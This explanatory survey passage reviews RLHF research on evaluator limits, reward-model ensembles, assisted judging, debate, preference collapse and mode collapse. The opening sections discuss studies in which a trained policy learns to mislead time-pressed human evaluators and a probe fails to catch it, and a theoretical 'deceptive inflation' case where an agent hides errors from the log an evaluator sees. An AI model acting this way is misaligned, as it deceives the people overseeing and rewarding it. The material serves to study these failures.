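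Wen and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and tested whether it could detect misleading answers. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on the policy trained with RLHF.

### Missing passages

The title *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* implies that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They inspected the code and found that neither reward model for question answering received the passage the questions were about during reinforcement learning. Without it, the reward models could reward plausible arguments but could not check whether they were correct.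 An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but the main text never explains the omission.

The policy did not have much more information. It was a version of Llama 2, which can read up to 4,096 tokens at a time, but the code cut each passage to a few hundred. According to GPT-4o, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. In the programming tasks, the code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

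They then gave the full passages to both the policy and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52 to about 50.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result entirely to the missing information, but their own follow-up doesn't support this. When they cut and withheld the passages again but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the change of model or prompt must also have mattered. Because they had no human evaluators, their experiments could not have detected a policy becoming more persuasive without becoming less accurate. They did not retrain a policy with the task-specific reward model or on the programming problems.

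Wen and colleagues replied to Chandna and colleagues that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, since real evaluators also work with limited information. Wen pointed out that the judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other ways to check an argument.

The reply is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but not of the claim that the experiment represents standard practice. A developer who wanted correct answers about a passage would show the passage to the reward model. The human measurements are still informative, because the evaluators had the passage yet were fooled more often after training. The policy had learned tricks by training against a reward model that could not check facts, and those tricks also worked on people who could have checked but had little time. How often this happens in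 better-designed training is an open question.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) is a theoretical analysis of RLHF with evaluators who see only part of what an agent did. In one example, the agent runs commands on a computer and the evaluator sees only a log. An agent that keeps errors out of the log can make its work look better than it was, which the paper calls *deceptive inflation*. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which the agent fills the log with unnecessary detail to keep suspicious evaluators from underrating its work.

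### Why more reward models do not help

Training several reward models, or a larger one, can reduce errors in predicting approval but not errors in the approval itself. Let $q(x,y)$ be the true quality of an answer and $b(x,y)$ the amount by which judges overrate it. Reward model $i$ then gives the score

$$r_i(x,y)=q(x,y)+b(x,y)+\varepsilon_i(x,y)$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is that model's own error in predicting the judges. If the average of $k$ such scores is $\bar r$ and the average of their errors is $\bar\varepsilon$, then

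$$\bar r=q+b+\bar\varepsilon,\qquad r_i-\bar r=\varepsilon_i-\bar\varepsilon$$

More models, larger models and more comparisons can all shrink $\bar\varepsilon$, but they do not change $b$. An uncertainty penalty does not detect $b$ because $b$ cancels out of the differences between the models, as did the shared errors that ensembles missed in earlier experiments.

Reward learning, as Liu and colleagues describe it, estimates a hidden utility from people's choices. A reward model that scores a persuasive falsehood lower than the judges did therefore fits the data worse, and training pushes it back towards their opinion. This happens even if the model learned in pretraining that the answer is false, as a large network may well have.

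Suppose a policy gives correct answers 50 per cent of the time, clumsy wrong answers 45 per cent and persuasive wrong answers 5 per cent. Hurried judges approve of 60 per cent of the correct answers, 41 per cent of the clumsy wrong ones and 65 per cent of the persuasive wrong ones. A perfect reward model scores each answer by its chance of approval. At β = 0.01, the exact solution multiplies the odds of a persuasive wrong answer against a correct one by $e^{5}$, or 148. The policy then gives persuasive wrong answers 94 per cent of the time. Approval rises from 52 to 65 per cent, and accuracy falls from 50 to 6 per cent. Using a hundred such reward models would produce the same policy, because they would all give the same scores.

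An ensemble of reward models could expose the error if its members learned from judges with different blind spots, for example hurried readers and experts with unlimited time. The improvement would then come from the additional judges.

### Judges with assistance

Developers could give judges more time, but this is expensive, and some answers are too difficult for most people to judge however long they have. Several teams have therefore tested whether AI assistance helps judges.

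Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how well people fact-check sentences written by Gemini (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). An AI checker with a search engine correctly judged 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences, while individual raters correctly judged 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, a majority vote of the raters was correct 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for the checker. The team used these 280 sentences to compare nine forms of assistance.

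Raters who saw only the checker's search results and quoted evidence were more accurate when its verdict was right (79.3 per cent, against 71.3 without help) and no less accurate when it was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85 per cent when the verdict was right, but raters also followed its wrong verdicts, so the overall gain disappeared. Relying on the checker where it was confident and on majority votes of evidence-assisted raters elsewhere gave 91.3 per cent accuracy on the full set. In a later round, however, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the full reasoning with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

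People also tend to look for confirmation of what a model has told them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions on which GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time, and told them it was usually but not always correct. Reading arguments for both answers before talking to the model did not help overall, though it helped when the model was wrong. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

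The results of a more recent study are less encouraging. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. One form of assistance showed raters up to three candidate answers with reasons. The other divided the task into smaller questions and filled in most of the answers. The team took the most common answer among three raters:

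| Accuracy of three raters | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Candidate answers, items the AI model got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions, all items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Smaller questions, items the AI model got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With the smaller questions, raters were more accurate overall but corrected far fewer of the model's errors. This could be worse for RLHF despite the higher accuracy, because a policy can exploit the errors that judges fail to correct. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons are observational, so the assistance may not have caused the whole difference. Each form of assistance also used a different AI model, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

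Their data show why people are still useful as judges. Human errors correlated at 0.41 with the errors of an AI model, while the errors of two AI models from different companies correlated at 0.60. Unassisted raters were right on 12.7 per cent of all items where Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong. But the team found no reliable way to tell in advance which items these were. Even the best rules for choosing between the human and the AI answer did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone.

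In debate, another form of assistance, AI models argue for opposing answers before a judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate helped only human judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that it also helps some AI judges, provided that the critic knows something useful and the judge checks its claims. Some judges checked less once a critic took part. One model, gpt-oss, checked in 67 to 82 per cent of cases with a single adviser, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with a debate.

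The experiments by Jain, Recchia, Shi and their colleagues tested judges on fixed answers and did not train a policy on the assisted judgements, so they cannot show how long an improvement in judging would last under optimisation. In the 2024 experiment, programmers withheld approval from about 70 per cent of the initial policy's wrong programs. The same programmers, using the same tools, withheld approval from only about 52 per cent of the wrong programs the policy wrote after training.

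## Divided opinions: how a small majority becomes near-unanimity

Judges can disagree without any of them being wrong, for example about whether tea is better than coffee. RLHF can turn such a split into a policy that nearly always gives the majority's preferred answer, as in the earlier example with a perfect reward model. How often the policy gives that answer depends on the size of the majority, β and the reference policy.

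### From a majority to near-certainty

Suppose that a share $p$ of labellers prefers answer 1 to answer 2. A reward model that fits their choices perfectly under Bradley-Terry gives the two answers rewards that differ by

$$r_1-r_2=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

because the logistic function turns exactly this difference back into $p$. The exact solution of the penalised objective multiplies the reference policy's odds by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$. Substituting the difference gives

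$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Training therefore raises the labellers' odds to the power $1/\beta$. At β = 0.1 that is the tenth power, and at β = 0.01 the hundredth. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the same result for both RLHF and DPO, and put the values of β that developers typically choose between 0.01 and 0.1. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, the trained policy gives answer 1 this often:

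| Labellers who prefer answer 1 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52.0% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% | practically 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 94.1% | 99.9999% | practically 100% |

At β = 0.1, a majority of 61.3 per cent is enough for the policy to give the popular answer 99 times in 100. At β = 0.01, 51.1 per cent is enough. With no penalty (β = 0), the policy always gives the popular answer, however small the majority.

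These figures describe the optimum. A training run that stops early ends up somewhere between the reference policy and the value in the table.

### The reference policy's own lean

The other factor in the formula is the reference policy's odds. In the running example, the reference policy outputs "Tea" 20 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of people prefer tea, the trained policy outputs "Tea" 27 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 93.5 per cent at β = 0.1.

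In between, at β = 0.23, the policy happens to reproduce the 60 per cent. But if 80 per cent of people preferred tea, matching them would take β = 0.5, and a developer normally uses one β for all prompts. If the reference policy already favours the popular answer more strongly than people do, no value of β will match them, because an accurate reward can only strengthen that preference.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case where the policy virtually disregards minority preferences. Xiao and colleagues argue that the objective itself produces the bias, so it would remain even with a perfect reward model. Other researchers had blamed overfitted reward models or the use of a single score for a diverse population. Xiao and colleagues also show that the policy still inherits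 the reference policy's bias if developers replace KL divergence with any other member of a broad family of measures, including chi-squared divergence.

The algebra is sound, but Xiao and colleagues' proof that the reference policy can cause a complete collapse assumes that the policy gives one of the two answers a relative probability of exactly 0 or 1. Language models rarely rule out an answer entirely. To find out how close real models come, Xiao and colleagues drew two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and from OPT-1.3B, a smaller open model, and compared the answers' probabilities under the reference policy. Very often one answer had nearly all of the combined probability. The reward models' preferences between the same answers were much more moderate.

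Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length cause these extremes. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so if each token has a probability of about one in five, ten extra tokens make an answer about ten million times less probable. Two answers that both recommend tea can differ by this much just because one is longer, so we can learn very little about opinions from such a ratio. To learn how often a policy recommends tea, we would have to draw many answers and count how many recommend it, a step this experiment did not include.

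### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues looked for a training objective whose optimum reproduces the labellers' split. They call this property *preference matching*, and they obtain it by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for variety:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The average of $-\log\pi$ is the policy's *entropy*, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many answers. To see why this works, let $\pi^*$ be the policy that gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. The objective equals $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ plus a constant, so it is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$. With two answers, the odds under $\pi^*$ are exactly $p/(1-p)$. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no other added term has this effect for every reward, apart from terms that don't change the optimum.

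The method produced bad text when applied directly to language models. Most possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and the entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability over them. The OPT model's answers had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step. Llama-2-7B repeated the word "thank" over and over in part of one reply.

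The team therefore kept the entropy bonus only for text whose probability under the reference policy exceeds a threshold, and used the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. The thresholds ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. No long answer is that probable, so they presumably apply to individual tokens, in which case the proof for whole answers does not fully carry over. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1, a threshold of 0.3 gave these results:

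| Measure | Standard RLHF | Preference matching |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the reward model's preferences | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Perplexity | 4.82 | 5.64 |
| Average length in tokens | 108 | 254 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| KL divergence from the reference policy | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The policy came closer to the reward model's preferences, but its answers more than doubled in length. Several other settings have average lengths of 256 or 257 tokens, so the answers were probably running into a length limit. This may explain part of the improvement, because the team calculated the divergence from the relative probabilities of pairs of answers. If nearly all answers are equally long, differences in length can no longer make those probabilities extreme.

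Oddly, the method reduced the measured entropy, although it was designed to increase variety. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the policy on answers that were already probable. At a KL divergence of 0.01, standard RLHF had barely changed the reference policy, so this comparison mostly concerns the policy's initial bias and does not test how strongly a small β exaggerates a majority.

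For OPT-1.3B at β = 1, the divergence fell at best from 1.17 to 0.89, or by 24 per cent. The 41 per cent improvement reported in the paper's abstract is for β = 0.1.

### Separate weights for variety and familiarity

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference policy but separate two effects that the KL penalty combines. The divergence can be written as a difference:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})-H(\pi)$$

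$H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy. The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is high when the policy gives answers that the reference policy considers improbable. In standard RLHF, a developer who lowers β to let the policy depart from the reference policy also lowers the reward for variety. *Soft Preference Learning*, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives the entropy its own weight α and leaves β as the weight of the cross-entropy. The odds become

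$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}=\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Standard RLHF is the case α = β, and the original form of preference matching is α = 1 with β = 0. If 60 per cent of people prefer tea and the reference policy says "Tea" 20 per cent of the time, the results are:

| α | β | Policy says "Tea" |
|---|---|---|
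| 0.1 | 0.1 | 93.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 79.2% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 56.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 60.0% |

Raising α resembles raising the *temperature*, which developers commonly do to make a finished model's output more varied. Temperature flattens the distribution for each token separately, so unlikely tokens accumulate over a long answer. Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the distribution over whole answers and keeps their order, so the most popular answer remains the most probable.

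Slocum and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. After DPO, the doctor was often called Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, one story turned into fragments of computer code. When α was twice β, the names and plots varied and the sentences stayed readable, though one story abruptly introduced an estranged brother.

For a more systematic test, the team drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and paired each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine combinations. The team also tested several existing sampling methods that cut off the least probable tokens, and Soft Preference Learning beat all of them in six of the nine combinations.

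The researchers also collected 32 responses to each of 60 political statements, and had GPT-4o-mini rate how far each response agreed with the statement. The new method produced a wider range of positions than standard DPO. The team did not compare the responses with a survey of real people, so we cannot tell whether the additional positions appeared in proportion to how many people hold them.

Variety also helps when a computer can try a problem many times and check the results. This table shows how often at least one of 128 attempts at a mathematics problem was correct, on the GSM8K collection of school problems and the harder MATH collection:

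| Problems | Standard DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | New method, α/β = 1.1 | New method, α/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| GSM8K, medium | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| MATH, hard | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |
| MATH, medium | 69.1% | 62.7% | 62.0% | 67.0% |

The gains are confined to hard problems and depend on the setting. Raising the temperature slightly is enough on its own to provide more than half of them. When the team combined both methods with a sampling rule that removes improbable tokens, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning on the hard MATH problems. On multiple-choice tests of knowledge, however, Soft Preference Learning made the model's stated probabilities more realistic and left its accuracy about the same.

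### When concentrating on the majority helps

Slocum and colleagues got the best results from values of α between standard training and proportional representation. They suggest that one reason is noise in the data. Raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time in the chat dataset, and much of this disagreement may be random error. If so, favouring the majority reduces the effect of those errors, as taking a vote would.

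Suppose that each labeller has a 60 per cent chance of judging a factual question correctly, and that their mistakes are independent. A policy that matched the labellers would give the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1, with an even reference policy, standard RLHF reduces this to 1.7 per cent. The policy's odds of answering correctly are then $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$. Bayes' rule would give the same odds that an answer was right if ten such labellers all chose it and both answers had seemed equally likely beforehand.

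The benefit disappears if the labellers share a misconception, because their mistakes are then no longer independent.

Xiao and colleagues want preference matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer. They also accept that a β below 1 can be useful if the reward model's scores are on the wrong scale, because dividing the scores by β rescales them. A developer still needs a way to tell which prompts to treat differently, because differing tastes and careless reading can produce the same 60–40 split in the comparisons. Asking the same labellers again would help to separate the two, since careless mistakes should vary while tastes should mostly stay the same.

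### What a single reward represents

With more than two answers, it becomes harder to say whose preferences the reward model has learned. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats this as a problem of *hidden context*, meaning anything, such as the labeller's identity, that affects a labeller's choice but is not given to the reward model as input. The paper proves that a single Bradley-Terry reward fitted to such choices ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of people who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

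If labellers compare every pair of answers equally often, the best-fitting rewards make each answer's predicted average win rate equal its observed one. An answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so the rewards rank the answers in the same order as their observed average win rates.

This order can contradict a majority. Suppose the model can suggest tea, coffee or cola. Of 100 labellers, 60 rank tea first, coffee second and cola last, and 40 rank coffee first, cola second and tea last.

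| Answer | Wins against tea | Wins against coffee | Wins against cola | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tea" | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| "Coffee" | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| "Cola" | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Sixty per cent of labellers prefer tea to coffee, but when the comparisons include cola, the fitted reward for "Coffee" is about 0.3 points higher than that for "Tea". With an even reference policy and β = 0.1, the trained policy outputs "Coffee" about 95 per cent of the time. If the developer leaves cola out, the policy outputs "Tea" 98 per cent of the time. The labellers' preferences are the same in both cases, so the choice of answers to compare can decide which preference the training exaggerates.

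Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the example, the tea drinkers could pretend to like coffee least. Coffee's average would fall to 40 per cent, and tea would win.

Comparisons also leave out how much the choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to American universities. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of financial aid for poorer students, but the information is very valuable to the minority who need it. Suppose that 80 per cent of users are wealthy and that each loses one unit of benefit when an answer mentions the grant, while each of the others gains 20. Mentioning the grant then brings an average benefit of 3.2 units per user, but answers that mention it lose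 80 per cent of comparisons. If the reference policy mentions the grant half the time and β = 0.1, the trained chatbot would mention it in about one in a million answers.

Borda count ranks answers by their average benefit if the differences between people amount to random noise that affects every answer in the same way. Otherwise it may not. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. They do not consider the average ideal either, because it can let a small group with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

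They propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range indicates that people disagree, or that they judged by different criteria. Disagreement within an ensemble, by contrast, results from limited data and should shrink as the data grow. They tested the model on Anthropic's comparisons, where some labellers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, an ordinary reward model trained on both sets scored the harmful reply higher 25.1 per cent of the time. Ranking answers by the bottom of their predicted range reduced this to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent.

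The team did not train a policy on these scores. Avoiding answers that some labellers strongly reject makes sense for safety. On a divisive political question, the same rule would favour an answer that nobody much dislikes, even if it does not represent both sides.

### Evidence from opinion surveys

Public opinion surveys can show whether deployed models express a narrower range of opinions than people do. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the options with the distribution of answers from the American public and from 60 demographic groups. Their similarity score is 1 when two distributions are identical. It falls as more probability has to be moved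 to make them match, or as it has to be moved further along an ordered scale such as "a great deal" to "not at all".

OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF, and the model typically gave one answer a probability above 0.99. It approved of Joe Biden more than 99 per cent of the time. On contentious topics its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates, without the disagreement within those groups. On a measure of how well a model represents a group's opinions, OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.77 both for liberals and for very conservative people. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 for liberals, the group it matched best, and 0.66 for very conservative people.

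This result fits the odds formula, but the comparison can't isolate the cause. OpenAI had also trained the model on demonstrations, and its labellers may have leaned towards certain views. AI21's model trained on human feedback behaved much like the company's base models. Santurkar and colleagues also caution that the probabilities a model assigns to the letters A to D may not predict what it writes in conversation.

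Later measurements are mixed. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that GPT-5 had the highest average similarity to human opinion across countries (0.86) and that GPT-3.5-Turbo was among the lower-scoring models. No model matched every country well. High similarity scores can also mislead. In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), which compared an OLMo model with 66 countries and regions, Mongolia came second largely because opinion there was spread almost evenly over the options. A model with no information about Mongolia could score well by spreading its probability evenly too.

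The same study distinguishes the probabilities a model gives to its own answers from the distribution it states when asked how public opinion is divided. The stated distribution was closer in shape to human opinion. A model can therefore describe a divided public fairly well and still give nearly the same answer every time.

Two other papers suggest that users cannot easily recover the missing variety. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) presented models with everyday situations and a choice of responses. The gap between models and people was large where people disagreed, and combining ten models from different families did not restore the range of human choices. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) found a similar problem with judgements of how likely something is. When the researchers raised the temperature, models often produced endless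 random tokens before their answers varied as much as people's. Pooling several models only narrowed the gap.

RLHF may not cause all of this narrowing. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) compared language models with conventional statistical models that predict how people will answer a survey. Both gave too narrow a range of answers. When little is known about a person, the safest prediction is close to the average, so some narrowing comes from the prediction task itself. The researchers also tested versions of two open models with their safety training removed. On their measure of variance, the score for OpenAI's gpt-oss rose from 0.85 to 0.90, but the score for Google's Gemma 3 fell from 0.67 to 0.45. Removing safety training does not undo everything a model has learned from human preferences, so these results don't establish how much of the narrowing RLHF causes.

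## Typical wording and the loss of variety

Training can narrow a policy's answers even when labellers do not hold opposing views. Many jokes about coffee are about equally good, yet a trained chatbot may tell the same one nearly every time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Verbalized Sampling* with five identical replies to the same request, each saying that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. Researchers call this loss of variety *mode collapse*, after the mode, the most probable value of a distribution.

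Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the preference data. Their hypothesis, *typicality bias*, is that labellers comparing answers slightly favour familiar and predictable text, even when it is no better. The idea comes from psychology, where experiments suggest people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easily read text as more truthful. A reward model would learn this bias along with labellers' other preferences.

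### From a slight lean to a stock answer

To put a number on familiarity, the team uses the logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model gives to an answer. The reward is then the answer's true quality $q$ plus a bonus for typicality with weight $\lambda$:

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+\lambda\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

(The paper writes α for this weight, and it has nothing to do with the λ of the ensemble penalty.) Substituting this reward into the exact solution of the penalised objective gives

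$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,(q(x,y)+\lambda\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))/\beta}\;=\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\lambda/\beta}\;e^{\,q(x,y)/\beta}$$

The bonus becomes an extra power of the reference probability. The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so training raises the original odds between them to the power $1+\lambda/\beta$.

Suppose the reference policy gives one of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. At λ = 0.6 and β = 0.1 the power is 7, so the odds of the first answer rise from 1.5 to $1.5^7$, or about 17, and its share grows to 94.5 per cent.

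| β | Power at λ = 0.6 | Share of the first answer, λ = 0.6 | Share of the first answer, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 65.7% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 70.9% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 94.5% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 13 | 99.5% | 60% |

These figures result from only a slight preference for the more typical answer. The two rewards differ by 0.6 × log 1.5, or 0.24 points, so about 56 per cent of labellers would choose that answer. The odds formula for divided labellers gives the same 94.5 per cent. Typicality bias is special because the majority always prefers the answer that the reference policy already favours, so the two preferences never offset each other.

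Training can also make an unusual answer rarer even when it is better than a typical one. This happens when its true quality is higher by less than those 0.24 points, because its total reward is then still lower.

### Estimating the bias

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates λ from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The paper takes 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and fits the Bradley-Terry formula to test whether an answer's probability under a pretrained model predicts which answer in a pair was rated more helpful. The estimate of λ is 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the pretrained model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. With all 28,283 pairs and an adjustment for differences in correctness, the estimates fall to 0.46 and 0.49.

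These numbers fit the formula less neatly than they seem to, because the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the team fitted λ to the average log-probability per token. The two are the same for a one-token answer. For a 100-token answer, a λ of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to a weight of only 0.0057 on the whole answer's log-probability, so at β = 0.1 the power is 1.06 instead of 6.7. If two such answers started with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, those probabilities would hardly change.

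The bias can still be strong for long answers, because their probabilities usually differ by much more than 60 to 40. In the HelpSteer pairs, an advantage of one standard deviation in log-probability per token multiplied the odds of the higher helpfulness rating by 1.42 to 1.47. At β = 0.1, training raises this factor to the tenth power, which multiplies the more typical answer's probability relative to the other's by at least 33. The data support a substantial effect, but not a power of 7 for whole essays.

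The team's measurements may also partly reflect real quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a pretrained model gives clumsy text a low probability. Their second check has the same weakness. They took 2,500 comparisons from each of four preference datasets and counted how often five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability. The shares ranged from 52 to 62 per cent and were lowest for the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues. A good language model might well reach such figures even if labellers cared only about quality. In one of the four datasets, the labels came from GPT-4, so they are not direct evidence about human taste.

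### Asking for several answers at once

The team's remedy, *verbalized sampling*, requires no training. For example, a user asks the model for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and can then pick one at random according to those probabilities. The team reasons that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any request. It therefore gives one particular joke when asked for a single joke, but when asked for several with probabilities, it may give a set that resembles the variety of the original model.

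The team tested this on models from several companies, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They collected 30 answers per prompt and converted each into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The diversity score is 100 per cent minus the average similarity of the embeddings. In a separate study, people rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

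| Task and measure | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, diversity score | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories, diversity score | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes, diversity score | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list provides between 59 and 89 per cent of the improvement in the diversity score. Human ratings of jokes are consistent with this, but people saw almost no benefit for stories unless the request included probabilities.

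Asking for probabilities should help most when some answers are more common than others, because a list counts each item once. The team asked GPT-4.1 to name a US state and compared the results with a distribution estimated from a large collection of web text. The KL divergence between the two was 0.54 when the model gave repeated single answers, 0.44 when it gave a list and 0.14 when it stated probabilities. Claude 4 Sonnet showed a similar pattern. The team calls the task a toy example.

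A later test was less favourable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports how much of the range of possible answers to simple questions a model covered in up to 100 attempts:

| Request | GPT-4o | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 92.8% | 92.4% |
| All answers, with probabilities | 87.2% | 93.8% |
| All answers, as a system instruction | 76.3% | 83.0% |
| Original verbalized-sampling prompt, as a system instruction | 77.6% | 89.3% |

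The original prompt did worse than a plain request for all answers, but most of that gap seems to come from using a system instruction (a standing instruction that precedes the user's message). Stating probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons and hurt in one. Asking for many answers at once is probably a more important part of the method than stating probabilities.

### Variety before and after RLHF

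*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared the variety of answers before and after RLHF. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the Reddit summaries and then trained it with PPO at β = 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from the model before PPO and 16 after.

After PPO, summaries of the same post shared far more words and phrases and were much closer in meaning. A third measure, which counts how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. This is unsurprising because good summaries of the same post should agree on the facts.

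Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts, taking one from each. PPO reduced variety here too, though much less. Best-of-16 with the same reward model did not reduce it on the measures of wording and meaning, so the researchers conclude that the reward model alone cannot explain the loss. But best-of-16 moves a policy by only about 1.8 nats, and PPO can move it much further, so the amount of optimisation may account for part of the difference.

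Initial tests on general instructions showed no meaningful loss of variety, although the measures were designed for short texts and the RLHF model's answers were longer. When the team strengthened the KL penalty, summaries of the same post became less varied. In the exact solution they would become more varied, because a stronger penalty keeps the model closer to the more varied starting model. PPO may stop well short of that solution, but the experiment does not show why variety fell.

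*Verbalized Sampling* reports more recent measurements from Tulu 3, an open family of models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The 70-billion-parameter base model's diversity score for single requests was 22.5 per cent, and it fell to 5.3 per cent after DPO. With verbalized sampling, the score after DPO was about 15 per cent, so users could still get about two thirds of the base model's variety by prompting this way.

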